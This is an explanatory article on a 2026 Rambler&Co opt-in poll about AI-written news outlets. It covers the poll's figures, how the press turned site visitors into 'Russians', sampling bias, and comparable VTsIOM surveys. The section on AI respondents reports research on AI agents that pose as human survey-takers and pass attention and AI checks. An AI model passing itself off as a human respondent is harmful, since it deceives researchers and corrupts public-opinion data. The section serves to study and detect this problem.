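# The October 2026 Rambler&amp;Co poll on news outlets written entirely by AI

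## What the poll asked and what it found

In the last week of October 2026, the Russian media company Rambler&Co asked visitors to its websites about news written by artificial intelligence. More than 2,000 people answered. About 37% said they would not read an outlet if AI wrote all its texts, and 11% said they would trust such an outlet more. The company also asked how AI could benefit the media, what people feared about it, and which kinds of text newsrooms could leave to it. Russian business and trade media reported the results on 2 and 3 November, mostly under headlines about what "Russians" think.

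News outlets with no human writers are an extreme case, so a poll about them could help show where readers' tolerance ends. However, the published accounts include little information about the respondents and differ on the wording of the question.

### Rambler&Co and its interest in AI

Rambler&Co is one of Russia's largest online publishers. Its properties include the news sites Lenta.ru and Gazeta.Ru, the Rambler portal, the sports site Championat, the business title Sekret Firmy, the car site Motor.ru and the technology site Ferra.ru, according to its profile on Standoff 365, a platform where outside hackers look for security flaws. The profile gives a monthly audience of 45.2 million people in 2023, citing the research company Mediascope.

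Rambler Group is owned by Sber, the state-controlled bank and technology company formerly known as Sberbank. According to EWDN's *Sber completes full acquisition of online media and entertainment group Rambler*, Sber bought 46.5% in August 2019, another 8.5% the following July, and then the remaining 45% from the billionaire Alexander Mamut. The companies that formally publish the news sites have a separate ownership structure. State Media Monitor, a project that tracks state-run media, describes it in its entry *Rambler&Co* (August 2026), using corporate records from November 2020. At that time, Sergei Shishkin's firm Medianna held slightly more than 80% of the media operating company, and a company controlled by Sber held slightly less than 20%. The ownership was split this way because Russian law limits foreign ownership of a media founder, and non-residents then held over 40% of Sber's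 capital. State Media Monitor could not confirm that the split still holds, found no document showing who controls editorial decisions, and removed Rambler&Co from its list.

The working ties are easier to see, and many of them involve AI. In June 2026, the Rambler portal put an AI agent on the video platform Rutube, according to CNews' *Портал «Рамблер» запустил ИИ-агента на Rutube* (2026). On 8 October, its thirtieth birthday, the portal launched an assistant that runs on GigaChat, Sber's language model. The Russian business daily Kommersant describes the assistant in *«Рамблер» запустил единого ИИ-помощника на базе «ГигаЧата»* (2026). It appears on the home page, in search and inside news stories. It takes into account the text the reader has open and the conversation so far, and calls on a specialised agent suited to the task. For example, someone reading about children's sport can ask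 which activity would suit their own child. The middle of the home page now holds an AI news digest, where readers can choose topics, request a shorter version and ask questions. Rambler&Co stressed that its editors and experts remain responsible for quality and checking.

A fortnight later Anna Ivanova, the portal's executive director, became head of Rambler Internet Holding, which combines the portal and its services. Her new job includes the "AI transformation" of its products. Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Анна Иванова назначена генеральным директором "Рамблер интернет-холдинга"* (2026) reported the appointment on 22 October, the day before the poll opened, and quoted Tatyana Dobrokhvalova, a Sber senior vice-president, who called AI a powerful resource for all the products.

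Ivanova had set out her view of AI in newsrooms ten days before her promotion, in *Как трансформируется медиабизнес в эпоху ИИ* (2026), a Rossiyskaya Gazeta article on how the media business is changing in the age of AI. By her figure, more than 70% of Russia's population use a neural network at least once a week, and people who can get an answer at once have less reason to click through to a story. Search engines sent 23.4% fewer users to media sites over the past year. In her account, dependence on the big platforms had already damaged newsrooms' work by then. Newsrooms prized speed and volume, most of their output was quick rewriting, and journalists wrote near-identical texts to suit other companies' rules.

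She calls AI transformation a path to the revival of good articles, because it gives publishers a reason to win readers directly instead of waiting for a platform to deliver them, but she does not propose letting machines do the writing. She also thinks few publishers will manage the change. A newsroom has to rethink its production and management, and the editor-in-chief has to learn skills that hardly exist in the industry yet. Replacing the editor with a manager from elsewhere would, she writes, kill the DNA of journalism. The company therefore publicly supported using AI alongside journalists that October, although the best-known figure from its poll is about AI replacing them.

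Rambler&Co has AI products to promote, so it has an interest in the poll's results. There is no sign that anyone slanted the questions, and the most quoted answer was awkward for a portal that had just rebuilt its home page around an assistant. The result that best fits the company's plans is that 56% supported further development of AI in the media under human control, which is roughly how the company describes its own product.

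### Written by AI, or with its help

A fully AI-written outlet is a news outlet in which AI writes every text, whether or not a person checks it. An AI-assisted text is written by a person who used AI for part of the work, such as research, editing or headlines. A reader who refuses to read a fully AI-written newspaper can still accept a reporter using AI to search the archive.

Ivanova's article is a good example of AI-assisted writing. A neural network wrote the opening, a brisk passage about lost Google traffic and the $250 million that News Corp got for its archive, and she labeled it with a heading that offers the main idea in one minute "from a neural network". The program also prepared a longer document, which Ivanova found interesting, even scholarly, but short on practical advice, emotion and strategic direction, so she wrote the rest of the article herself. If every item on Lenta.ru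 were produced the way that opening was, Lenta.ru would be a fully AI-written outlet, even if an editor read each item before publication.

Much of the everyday use of AI by Russian journalists looks like assistance. CNews' *Поиск вместо копирайтинга* ("Search instead of copywriting", 2026) reported in September that neural networks had become the main tool for working with information for almost 70% of journalists, and that over two years journalists had stopped using them mainly to write texts. But assistance is hard to separate from AI authorship, because a person who accepts paragraph after paragraph from a program is at some point an author in name only. In an August survey of 111 young journalists, covered in CNews' *Исследование Rambler&Co и «ШУМ»: Нейросети в медиа* (2026), 68% used AI in producing texts.

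The Rambler&Co poll, at least as the press reported it, mixed articles written entirely by AI with AI assistance to journalists. Participants could entrust headlines, among other formats, to AI, and a machine-made headline on a journalist's story is assistance. The Swiss study that Scheidegger describes in *Swiss People Highly Skeptical towards AI in Journalism* avoided this by asking specifically about articles that AI had created entirely.

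### The figures

Kommersant's *Rambler&Co* (2026), a short item from 2 November, reports that the poll ran on Rambler&Co's own sites from 23 to 29 October 2026 and that more than 2,000 internet users took part. It was presumably an opt-in poll, so its percentages describe only the people who saw it and chose to answer. Kommersant does not give respondents' ages or regions, name the sites that carried the questions, or mention any weighting of the answers. *Будущее в дискурсе медиа и установках общества* (2025), a study of attitudes to the future by Rambler&Co's partner PR News, also used an online poll on the company's sites but includes a page on methodology.

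The table combines the published results. The figures on reactions, formats and human control come from Kommersant. The full set of benefits comes from *Исследование Rambler&Co* (2026), which the technology news site CNews published on 3 November and credits to the company's representatives.

| Subject | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction | Would not read an outlet if AI wrote all its texts | 37% |
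| | Neutral | 17% |
| | Surprised, but would find it normal for the modern world | 14% |
| | Trust in the outlet would grow | 11% |
| Main benefit of AI for the media | No spelling or punctuation errors | 63% |
| | More interesting visuals | 12% |
| | More time for investigations and reporting | 12% |
| | Better personal recommendations | 9% |
| | Faster preparation and delivery of news | 4% |
| Formats AI could be trusted with | Instructions and explainer cards | 27% |
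| | Headlines | 21% |
| | Sports news | 20% |
| | Breaking Russian and international news | 10% |
| Further development of AI in the media | Support, with human control | 56% |

The four reactions add up to 79%. If participants could give only one answer, as the options suggest, about a fifth of them, more than 400 people, chose something that Kommersant does not report. Sostav, a marketing trade site, summarizes Kommersant's item in *37% россиян не будут читать СМИ* (2026) and does not report these answers either. Rounding could change the 21-point gap by two points at most.

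That missing fifth matters because the reported answers are closer to balance than the headlines suggest. In total, 42% of participants were neutral, would find the change normal or would trust the outlet more, while 37% would refuse to read. An editor could fairly have written that more participants would accept AI texts than refuse to read them. But the unfavourable share would rise to 58% if all the unreported answers were unfavourable but milder than refusal, and stay at 37% if they were all indifferent or undecided.

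The gap probably includes an answer for people who would trust the outlet less but keep reading it, since the list had one for people whose trust would grow. "Hard to say" is another likely answer. Either would change what the result means, because an outlet that people read with less trust is in a different position from one that nobody reads.

The options also measure different things. Refusal to read is a stated intention rather than observed behaviour, surprise is a feeling, and trust is a judgement about the outlet. Someone who would be surprised, trust the outlet less and still read it had to pick the closest option.

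Most of the coverage also omits figures on fears. CNews lists fears among the subjects Rambler&Co asked about, but Kommersant and Sostav print no numbers for them. Both report which benefit of AI came first but not which danger did.

Unlike the reactions, the benefit answers add up to exactly 100%. This suggests that each participant picked one main benefit from a list of five, and that either the list had no "none" option or the company left such answers out of its percentages. If there was no such option, even people who would never open a fully AI-written outlet had to name something good about AI. Correct spelling is the most modest benefit on the list, and a sceptic could choose it without conceding anything, so the 63% it received is weak evidence of enthusiasm. The 4% for speed is perhaps more telling, because much of the commercial case for automated news rests on publishing faster.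 But a forced choice shows only that few people put speed first, and others may still value it.

The figures for formats are harder to interpret because they add up to 78%, which is possible with either a single-choice or a multiple-choice question. If participants could choose only one format, the 10% for breaking news are those who thought it the most suitable job for AI, and many of the 27% who chose instructions might have accepted machine-written headlines too. If they could choose as many as they liked, nine in ten declined to let AI write breaking news and almost three-quarters would not trust it even with a set of instructions, a far more negative result than the 37%. In both cases, explanatory material ranks highest and urgent news well below it.

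The 56% support for AI under human control is compatible with almost any view of fully AI-written outlets. Since 56 and 37 add up to less than 100, these supporters and the 37% who would refuse to read such outlets could be entirely separate groups, but every refuser could also be a supporter. "Human control" also covers an outlet in which AI writes everything and an editor approves each item, so the 56% figure does not show that a majority prefers AI-assisted journalism to the fully AI-written kind.

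### What the question was

Kommersant and CNews describe different situations. Kommersant's first sentence reports that people say they will not read an outlet if AI writes all its texts. According to CNews, Rambler&Co asked how people would react if texts from a neural network appeared in their favourite outlet. That could mean only a few automated match reports beside the work of its usual columnists. Regular readers of an outlet also have habits and loyalties that would make them slower to leave it.

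Both accounts may be accurate. The question could have been the one in CNews, with the word "all" in one of the answers, such as "I will not read it if AI writes everything". This would explain why Kommersant uses "all" for the 37% but refers only to media "with AI texts" for the 17% who were neutral.

If that guess is right, the answers do not lie on a single scale. The 37% were rejecting an outlet written entirely by AI, and some of them might accept an occasional AI text. Participants who were neutral, surprised or more trusting were reacting to however many AI texts they imagined, and may never have pictured an outlet with nothing else in it. The comparison between 42% and 37% would then mean much less. If every participant saw the question in Kommersant's form, the comparison stands. The questionnaire would show which wording participants saw, but Kommersant and Sostav only paraphrase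 it. It is safe to say only that 37% said they would not read an outlet if AI wrote all its texts. The share who object to AI texts in general is unknown.

Kommersant's own headline goes further. It drops the word "all" and says that every third person will not read media with texts from AI. Taken literally, this would mean that those people avoid any site with even one AI-written item, including Rambler's home page, which carries an AI digest.

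The 63% figure changed meaning in a similar way. In CNews, it comes from a question about potential benefits, and 63% pointed to the complete elimination of spelling and punctuation errors. Kommersant keeps the remark that correct language was the main potential benefit, but then writes that 63% "stated" that such texts contain no errors of this kind. Sostav omits the benefit and reports that 63% think AI-written texts have no spelling or punctuation errors. The CNews version reports a preference among five advantages, which does not show that respondents believed this, because a person can choose clean spelling as the most useful thing AI might offer without supposing that AI always delivers it. The figure does not concern factual errors in any of the three versions.

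### How site visitors became "Russians"

Kommersant's article refers throughout to respondents and internet users, and says where the poll took place. Sostav published its summary 49 minutes later, under a headline that says 37% of Russians will not read an outlet if AI writes all its texts. That headline includes the word "all", which Kommersant's headline left out, but it also refers to Russians, which Kommersant did not. Sostav's article mentions "surveyed Russians" but omits the number of participants, the dates and the fact that the poll ran on Rambler&Co's sites, so someone who read only Sostav could not tell the poll from a national survey.

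Sostav is not the only outlet to do this. The title of the CNews item, which came from Rambler&Co's representatives, refers to how Russians regard AI in the media, but the text says the company asked internet users. The wording may well have started with the company.

Coverage of earlier Rambler&Co polls also presented respondents' answers as those of Russians in general. In July 2026 Rambler&Co asked internet users about AI in daily life. CNews' *Исследование Rambler&Co* (2026), whose title opens with the same words as the November item's, reported that 89% of Russians had good experience of neural networks. RIA Novosti's *Исследование* (2026) reported from the same poll that almost half of Russians were ready to turn to AI for help. TASS covered an earlier joint poll by Sber and Rambler&Co, released ahead of an AI conference, under the headline *One in four Russians use AI in daily life*,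 though its first sentence has the more careful "Russians surveyed".

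## How much a poll of a website's own visitors can show

Whether the 37% figure from Rambler&Co's poll also holds for Russians in general depends on how the poll recruited its respondents. For a probability sample, the pollster picks at random from a list that covers nearly everyone, such as all the home addresses in a country, so each member of the population has a known chance of being asked. An opt-in poll takes whoever sees it and chooses to answer. Respondents may belong to a panel that pays for completed surveys, or they may come across the questions on a page they opened for something else. Rambler&Co's poll was almost certainly of this last kind, which *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels*, a 2023 report by the American polling organisation Pew Research Center, calls an "intercept".

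In *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, the Harvard statistician Xiao-Li Meng (2018) compares random sampling to tasting soup. If the soup is well stirred, one spoonful is enough to judge the flavour, however large the pot. Random selection serves the same purpose as stirring. Without it, collecting more responses is like taking more spoonfuls from the surface of an unstirred pot, from which the cook learns more only about the surface.

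Random samples are also incomplete, because many people ignore the invitation and nobody knows beforehand who will. But the pollster has a list of everyone invited and can work out who is missing, whereas a website that posts a questionnaire has no such list.

### From visitor to respondent

The poll could reach only people who opened one of Rambler&Co's sites between 23 and 29 October. It left out people who get their news only from television, Telegram channels or competing sites. It also favoured heavy users, since someone who opens Lenta.ru five times a day had many more chances to see the questions than someone who visits once a month. The choice of site also matters, because football fans on Championat may not think about authorship the way readers of political news do, and visitors to the Rambler portal had just seen its home page rebuilt around an AI assistant.

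Next, the visitor had to notice the poll. A banner on every page would reach a wider group than a box beside a story about neural networks, which would reach people who already read about the subject.

Most people probably dropped out at the third step, the decision to answer. Rambler&Co's sites had a monthly audience of 45.2 million in 2023, so 2,000 respondents are about one in 22,000. Fewer people visited in a single week, and many of them may never have seen the poll, but the respondents are still a tiny, self-selected part of the readership. Finally, those who chose to answer had to get through questions about reactions, benefits, fears and formats. People with little interest in the subject are the most likely to give up halfway, and it is unclear from the coverage whether "more than 2,000" counts everyone who started or only those who finished.

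Polling a site's own visitors could have pushed the 37% up or down, and the arguments for each are about equally strong. People who visit news sites care about news more than the average person does, and may care more about who writes it. Irritation can also prompt people to answer a poll. On the other hand, these visitors come across AI tools online and may be more used to them than the rest of the country. The 89% with good experiences of AI in the company's July poll, which CNews covered, does not suggest a hostile audience, although people who like AI may also be keener to answer questions about it. If the October respondents were similar, a national sample might contain more refusers than 37%.

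A poll about AI also attracts people with strong opinions on either side, while indifferent people are less likely to answer. The poll would then undercount the indifferent and overstate both the 37% who would refuse and the 11% who would trust the outlet more.

More information about the method would narrow these possibilities. Kommersant leaves out the respondents' ages and regions, which a reader could compare with the census. Weighting, which gives more influence to answers from underrepresented groups, would correct some of the differences, but a 60-year-old who clicks on AI polls may still hold different opinions from one who does not. The coverage also does not give the order of the answers, how many people saw the poll, or whether one person could answer repeatedly. A few repeat answers would hardly change the results, but a hundred extra clicks on "my trust would grow" would raise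 that answer's share from 11% to about 15%.

Other online pollsters publish at least part of this information. YouGov's *What do the public think of AI-written articles* gives the sample size of 2,014 British adults, the dates in February 2026, and the characteristics used for weighting, including age, gender and education. Good Authority's *A viral poll result got debunked* points out that YouGov also draws its samples from an opt-in panel. Disclosing these details does not make a sample random, but it lets outsiders judge how far the pollster tried to correct for this.

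### The arithmetic of 2,000 answers

If the 2,000 respondents were a random sample, the standard error of a 37% result would be √(0.37 × 0.63 / 2,000), or about 1.1 percentage points. The usual 95% margin of error would be 1.96 times as large, or about ±2.1 points. This margin accounts only for chance variation in who is selected, not for differences between people who answer and people who do not, so attaching it to an opt-in poll gives a false impression of precision.

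Meng derived an exact expression for the whole error, which holds for any sample, random or not:

error = ρ × √((N − n) / n) × σ

The error is the difference between the sample average and the population average. N is the size of the population, and n is the number of people who answered. σ is the standard deviation of the opinion across the population, which is about 0.48 for a yes-or-no opinion held by about 37% of people. ρ is the correlation, across the population, between answering the poll and holding the opinion. If refusers and everyone else are equally likely to answer, both ρ and the error are zero. The formula follows from algebra and assumes only that people's recorded answers are true.

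If the population is rounded to 100 million, the middle term is √(99,998,000 / 2,000), or about 224. A correlation of only 0.001 then gives an error of 0.001 × 224 × 0.48, or about 11 points. That is five times the margin for a random sample, and it would make the 2,000 answers no more accurate than a random sample of 20 people.

This calculation illustrates the danger. It does not estimate the error in the Rambler&Co poll, because nobody knows what the correlation was.

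A correlation of 0.001 is small mainly because almost nobody in a population of 100 million answered. It corresponds to about 26 answers from every million refusers and 17 from every million others. Refusers would then be roughly one and a half times as likely to take part, a sizeable but believable difference for a subject that annoys people. Random selection typically holds the correlation to around 0.0001, which the formula converts to the standard error of 1.1 points.

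The same reasoning applies to the published result of 37%. If refusers were one and a half times as likely as others to answer the poll, about 28% of the population would refuse. If they were two-thirds as likely, the true share would be about 47%. It would be about 23% if they were twice as likely to answer, and about 54% if they were half as likely.

Collecting more answers in the same way would not make the poll much more accurate. Meng used a large survey of American voters to estimate the correlation between taking part and saying one would vote for Donald Trump in 2016, and found it was about −0.005. With that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people, 1% of the electorate, are as accurate as a random sample of about 400. The biostatistician Thomas Louis gives an example with a larger correlation in his lecture slides. If the correlation is 0.05 in a population of 50 million, a self-selected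 web sample needs at least 10 million people to be more accurate than a random sample of 100.

Limiting the poll's conclusions to Rambler&Co's own readers does not remove the problem. With a population of 45.2 million, a correlation of 0.001 still produces an error of about 7 points.

### Opt-in polls against known facts

The best evidence of how far opt-in polls miss in practice comes from Pew Research Center, which has an interest in the matter because it runs its own probability panel. In the summer of 2021, it gave the same questionnaire to three opt-in samples and three probability panels, with 29,937 American adults in total. It compared the results with 28 figures from official records and high-quality government surveys, on subjects such as voting, health and work. Pew reported that the opt-in samples missed by an average of 5.8 percentage points and the probability panels by 2.6.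 For adults under 30, the opt-in error averaged about 11 points.

These were professional opt-in samples with quotas for age, gender, race and education, and Pew weighted all six samples in the same way. A website questionnaire with no known quotas or weighting has had less correction. However, the benchmarks were mostly facts about people's lives, so the errors don't directly show how far off the samples would be on opinions. All three random samples also overstated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points, while two of the opt-in samples came within a point of the right figure.

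In the best-known case of an opt-in poll going wrong, a December 2023 poll by The Economist and YouGov found that one in five young Americans thought the Holocaust was a myth. The result made international news, as Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) recounts. The following month, Pew Research Center asked 5,140 members of its own panel the same question in the same words. Its *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* reports that 3% of adults under 30 agreed, compared with 20% in the opt-in poll. The share of young adults who wanted abortion always illegal, or legal only in special circumstances, was 23% in Pew's poll and 48% in the opt-in poll.

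Pew blames "bogus respondents", people who click through surveys as fast as possible to collect a reward. Its methodologist Andrew Mercer measured them again in a poll of 11,114 people in November 2024. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) describes four trap questions in the poll, to which the true answer was almost certain to be no. Ten per cent of respondents said they had visited the International Space Station, and 6% said they used Fizzypress, a social network that Pew had made up. Eighteen per cent answered yes to at least one of the four.

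Much of this may not apply to Rambler&Co. None of the coverage mentions a reward, and without one people have little reason to rush through a questionnaire about journalism. The poll's main weakness is more likely to be that its respondents, though sincere, differ from the people who did not take part. But unpaid people can be careless too, so some of Mercer's findings about careless answering are still relevant. He showed half of the respondents the answers in one order and half in the reverse order. Coming first gained an answer 7 points on average over 13 questions, and 9 points on one question about immigration. The share for "I will not read it" may therefore be a few points too high if Rambler&Co listed that answer first, or a few points too low if it was last.

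Random selection does not guarantee an accurate poll either. Courtney Kennedy, who led Pew Research Center's work on methods, says in the center's *Q&A* that some recent election polls with random samples were far off because the pollsters had weighted them badly. Enns and Marshall (2026) go further in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic*, arguing that a random sample should no longer count as proof of quality. They work for Verasight, a firm that sells both random-sample and opt-in surveys. Even if they are right, their argument gives no reason to trust an undocumented opt-in poll, because readers who can't judge a poll by the type of sample alone need the details of how it was done.

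### AI systems among the respondents

In 2025 and 2026 researchers began to worry that some survey respondents were not people. The political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI agent in 2025 that answered a survey coherently and passed his checks for attention and for AI. To find out how common such agents are, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues surveyed 893 respondents from seven commercial platforms for *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (2026). They also gave the survey to 211 people in person to see how often humans would fail the tests. Their five best tests included the rhythm of typing and instructions in transparent text that only a machine would read. Of those surveyed in person, 2.4% failed at least one of the five. On the platforms, the rate ranged from 6% at Prolific to 41% on Amazon's MTurk, which has since stopped taking new customers.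 Some of those failures may have been people who pasted in text or looked things up.

Zhang and colleagues asked all respondents how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. Those who failed the tests gave an average rating of 2.47, compared with 1.04 for those who passed, so machine answers made opinion look friendlier to AI than it was. Similar contamination in the Rambler&Co poll would be more likely to inflate the 11% than the 37%.

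Researchers disagree about how serious the problem is. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood and others overstate it by treating separate risks as one. One of these critics works for Prolific and another used to advise it, and the journal that had published Westwood's paper rejected their reply. The researcher Leib Litman found that many apparent bots are people abroad with poor English who want the fee, as the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) found that the browser agents it tested often admitted to being AI and declined surveys that were not meant for them.

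People have little financial reason to use an agent to answer an unpaid poll on a news site. The only agent that escaped every test Zhang and colleagues tried on it cost $6.23 per survey to run, and each survey paid $1. That cost would not deter somebody who wanted to sway the Rambler&Co result for other reasons. Nothing suggests that anybody did this, but it would be hard to detect afterwards, because the most revealing test examined typing and people answer the poll with clicks.

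Stricter checks on respondents can also bias the sample. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, warn that if surveys required proof of identity, people with reasons to avoid registration would drop out, bringing back the sampling bias that online research had reduced. A compulsory login on Rambler&Co's sites would make repeat answers harder, but it would also exclude readers unwilling to link their opinions to an account.

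### An outlet nobody had seen

Even in a perfect sample, participants would have had to imagine a news outlet written entirely by AI, and the published accounts of the poll mention no details to help them. One person may have imagined a careless site full of invented facts, and another a reliable service with football scores and exchange rates. These two people could give opposite answers even if they agreed about both kinds of outlet. A question that specified the subject, the price and whether an editor checks the texts would reduce this variation, but the answers would apply only to the outlet it described.

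"I would not read it" is also a stated intention, and stating it takes no effort. Some people may mean it as a forecast, and others as an objection to the idea. Pew similarly suspects that a question as charged as the one about the Holocaust draws expressive answers that do not match what people believe. Acting on the intention later takes effort, because the reader has to find out that AI writes everything, remember having objected, and have another source of news.

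Surveys are unreliable even about things people have already done. In Mercer's poll, 84% of self-described registered voters said they had voted in 2024, while a better estimate was about 77%. False claims may not explain the whole gap, because politically active people are also more willing to take surveys. But these respondents were asked about a familiar act less than two weeks after it took place. People's predictions about whether they would read a kind of outlet they may never have seen deserve less confidence. What readers did when such outlets appeared is better evidence.

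The list of answers mixes behaviour with attitude, which makes the results harder to interpret. People read newspapers they distrust and ignore ones they consider excellent, so the 26-point difference between the 37% and the 11% is not a net loss of trust. Rambler&Co could have solved this by asking separately whether people would read the outlet more, less or not at all, and whether they would trust it more or less. It could also have asked a randomly chosen half of the participants about an outlet with some AI texts and the other half about one in which AI writes everything. This would have measured how much the word "all" matters to these readers, even though they were volunteers.

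### What such a poll is good for

Polls like this save money and time. Rambler&Co had its answers in a week, from people who were already on its pages. Pew has to post letters to randomly chosen addresses and offer a telephone option to people reluctant to go online. A publisher with a modest question may reasonably decide that Pew's method is not worth the expense. Kennedy accepts that opt-in polls sometimes match random ones on all adults' opinions about a general topic, but says they do worst with young adults and with rare behaviour or beliefs. On that view, the 37% is more reliable than the 11%, because a small number of insincere answers can make up much of a small percentage.

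A publisher also has a legitimate interest in its own audience. If about 740 visitors say they would leave, an editor learns that more than a handful of the site's readers object. The poll could become more useful if the company repeated it each year with the same wording and placement, because the method alone would not easily explain a large change between years.

Large differences within the poll are more reliable than the individual percentages. About 27% would entrust instructions and explainer cards to AI, and 10% breaking news. If each participant chose one format, the two groups could be equal in the population only if people who favoured instructions were 2.7 times as likely to take part as people who favoured breaking news, and there is no obvious reason for such a difference. For refusal and greater trust to be equally common, refusers would have to be 3.4 times as likely to answer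 as the more trusting group. That is possible, since annoyance is a strong motive, but it would require a much larger distortion than moving 37% to 28%. The one-point gap between headlines and sports news is too small to mean anything, and the three-point gap between people who would be surprised and people who would trust the outlet more is only slightly more informative.

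## What other surveys in Russia found

Two months before the October poll, Rambler&Co partnered with SHUM, a national prize for young people in media and journalism, to survey people about AI in the media. More than 2,500 users answered on Rambler&Co's sites, and SHUM put its own questions to 111 young journalists. CNews published both sets of results on 18 August, again crediting the company's representatives.

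### Readers and young journalists in August

Of the users, 55% said they would rather read texts by a person, and 45% were interested in the "handwriting" of a neural network. A reader can be curious about a program's style and still prefer a favourite columnist, though CNews describes opinion as dividing roughly in half. The shares add up to 100%, so there was probably no answer for people who don't care who wrote a text. The 45% may include many of them, since they had little reason to say they preferred a human author.

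Users also chose which uses of AI they found acceptable. 24% chose infographics, data visualisations and explanatory diagrams, 14% short news items and digests, 11% photographs and illustrations, and 7% video. The remaining 44% would accept AI only in administrative work. These figures also add up to 100%, so each person probably picked one answer, and some of those who chose diagrams may also have accepted AI digests. CNews lists no answer for people who want no AI in the media at all, so they may have chosen administrative work as the closest answer to a refusal.

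The young journalists were much more comfortable with the technology. About 82% used it in their work, most often for texts, and 8% refused to use it on principle. But 73% said they always recheck and filter what AI produces. When asked about their own future, 82% said AI could supplement a media worker's job without fully replacing the person, and 9% expected to be replaced soon.

CNews concludes that the general audience is accepting AI more slowly than journalists are, but it compares journalists' use of AI with readers' approval of it. A reporter who uses AI every day to tidy up paragraphs may not want to read a newspaper written by it, and CNews gives no answers from the journalists on that point. The group of journalists is also small, so each person counts for almost a percentage point, and people in contact with a youth media prize are probably keener on new tools than the average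 journalist.

Another of CNews' comparisons conflicts with the readers' answers. After texts, the journalists mostly used AI for social media pictures and for photographs to go with articles. CNews says the audience views this content more favourably, but fewer readers chose photographs and illustrations than chose short news items. Only infographics and diagrams ranked above news.

### Why August and October do not make a trend

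Rambler&Co recruited respondents for both of its polls on its own sites and asked about the same subject. In August 55% preferred human authors, and in October 37% would refuse to read a fully AI-written outlet. These figures don't show that opinion softened, because refusing to read something is a much stronger reaction than preferring something else. A reader could have given the "human" answer in August and a neutral one in October without changing their mind.

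The August and October questions about formats offered different answers, so comparing them can suggest either a fall or a rise in acceptance. In August, 14% chose short news items and digests. In October, 10% would let AI write breaking Russian and international news, according to Kommersant, which suggests a fall. However, the October list had a separate answer for sports news, which 20% chose. If participants could pick only one format, 30% chose some kind of news, which suggests that acceptance doubled. Someone who wanted automated match reports would have chosen news briefs in August and sports news in October. The October list also included headlines and, as far as the coverage shows, had no answer like the administrative one that 44% chose in August.

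The respondents may have changed too. The Rambler portal launched its AI assistant between the two polls, so some visitors had a new experience of AI. Even if the questions had been identical, the results would not have shown whether a difference came from that launch or from a wider change in opinion.

Explanatory material came first both times despite the change in wording, with 24% for infographics and diagrams in August and 27% for instructions and explainer cards in October. This is weak evidence about Russians in general, but it suggests that the order in the October poll was not peculiar to one questionnaire.

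### What VTsIOM found by telephone

VTsIOM, the state-owned polling organisation, uses methods better suited to describing the whole country. RIA Novosti reports that VTsIOM surveyed 1,600 adults across Russia by telephone on 3 July 2026, with a stated margin of error of no more than 2.5 percentage points. As usual, that margin covers only random sampling error, but the pollster chose whom to call, so nobody could volunteer to take part.

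Among respondents, 67% said AI should be used only in some areas of life, 19% wanted it everywhere, and 9% opposed its use in principle. *Этика искусственного интеллекта* ("The ethics of artificial intelligence", VTsIOM, 2026) gives the 2023 figures as 67%, 18% and 11%. These changes are too small to mean much, and VTsIOM calls attitudes stable. Men (24%) and millennials (27–29%) were somewhat more likely than average to want AI everywhere.

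In 2023, 69% of respondents considered it necessary to label products, images and decisions made with AI. The share rose to 73% in 2024 and 77% in 2026. If the 2023 survey was about as large as the latest one, chance could explain a difference of about three points, so the eight-point rise is probably real. It doesn't necessarily reflect growing hostility to AI, because some people want labels so that they can avoid AI texts, while others would read the texts anyway but want to know.

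Neither VTsIOM's summary nor the press accounts of the survey list news among the main results. The 67% who would limit AI to some areas may or may not include journalism in those areas. The 9% who reject AI everywhere would presumably reject it in newspapers too, but they are far fewer than the 37% in Rambler&Co's poll who would refuse a fully AI-written outlet. If that poll is even roughly right, most people who would refuse such an outlet accept AI somewhere else.

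In the result closest to the question of authorship, 82% want AI used only as an assistant that can suggest options while a person decides. That view is compatible with a fully AI-written outlet that has an editor in charge, as is the view of the 56% who supported AI under human control in the October poll.

Oleg Mavrin, an expert at VTsIOM, offered Rossiyskaya Gazeta an explanation for this caution. He said AI nearly always outperforms people at narrow, well-defined tasks, but has no inner standard of truth and cannot answer for the consequences of its decisions. That could explain why a reader would accept an automated exchange-rate table but refuse an automated report on a criminal trial, where a mistake can ruin someone's life. This is Mavrin's interpretation, as the published results show what people would permit but little about why.

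### A Russian survey that did ask about news

VTsIOM had asked about news articles two months earlier, in an online survey of 1,600 adults on 9 and 10 May 2026. The survey repeated questions that Pew Research Center had asked 5,023 Americans in June 2025. Respondents came from VTsIOM-Online, which VTsIOM describes as a probability panel, so the survey is a much better guide to Russian internet users than Rambler&Co's polls.

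Among Russian internet users, 45% would think worse of news articles if AI had been used to create them, according to Prime's *Каждый пятый россиянин пользуется ИИ почти постоянно* (2026), a news agency report mainly about how often people use AI. The American figure was 56%.

VTsIOM's result is the best available check on Rambler&Co's 37%, and the two figures are not far apart, but they measure different reactions to different things. Thinking less of an article is a milder response than giving up an outlet, so one would expect more people to report it. But an outlet written entirely by AI is a more extreme case than a single article, and should put more people off. These differences work in opposite directions, and nobody knows how large either one is. VTsIOM's result makes it believable that a large minority of Russians object to AI-written news, but it can't confirm that 37% would stop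 reading such an outlet.

The situation respondents imagined also matters. Pew Research Center's *From political speeches to songs, how would Americans react* describes seven scenarios in which people learn only afterwards that AI was involved in something a person would traditionally do, so some of the disapproval may be a reaction to not having been told. Rambler&Co's participants were judging an outlet they already knew was written by AI. Since 77% of Russians favour labelling, the surprise could account for a good part of the 45%, and an outlet that was open about its methods might do better.

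The two countries also differed unusually widely on news, by 11 points, a gap that chance would not easily explain. Similar shares of Russians and Americans said that a politician's speech written with AI would lower their opinion of the candidate (68% and 71%) and that they would view an AI treatment plan less favourably (44% and 45%). Russians may be more tolerant of AI in journalism specifically, or they may expect less of journalism to begin with. Timing could also explain part of the gap, because AI tools became better and more familiar in the eleven months between the 2025 and 2026 surveys.

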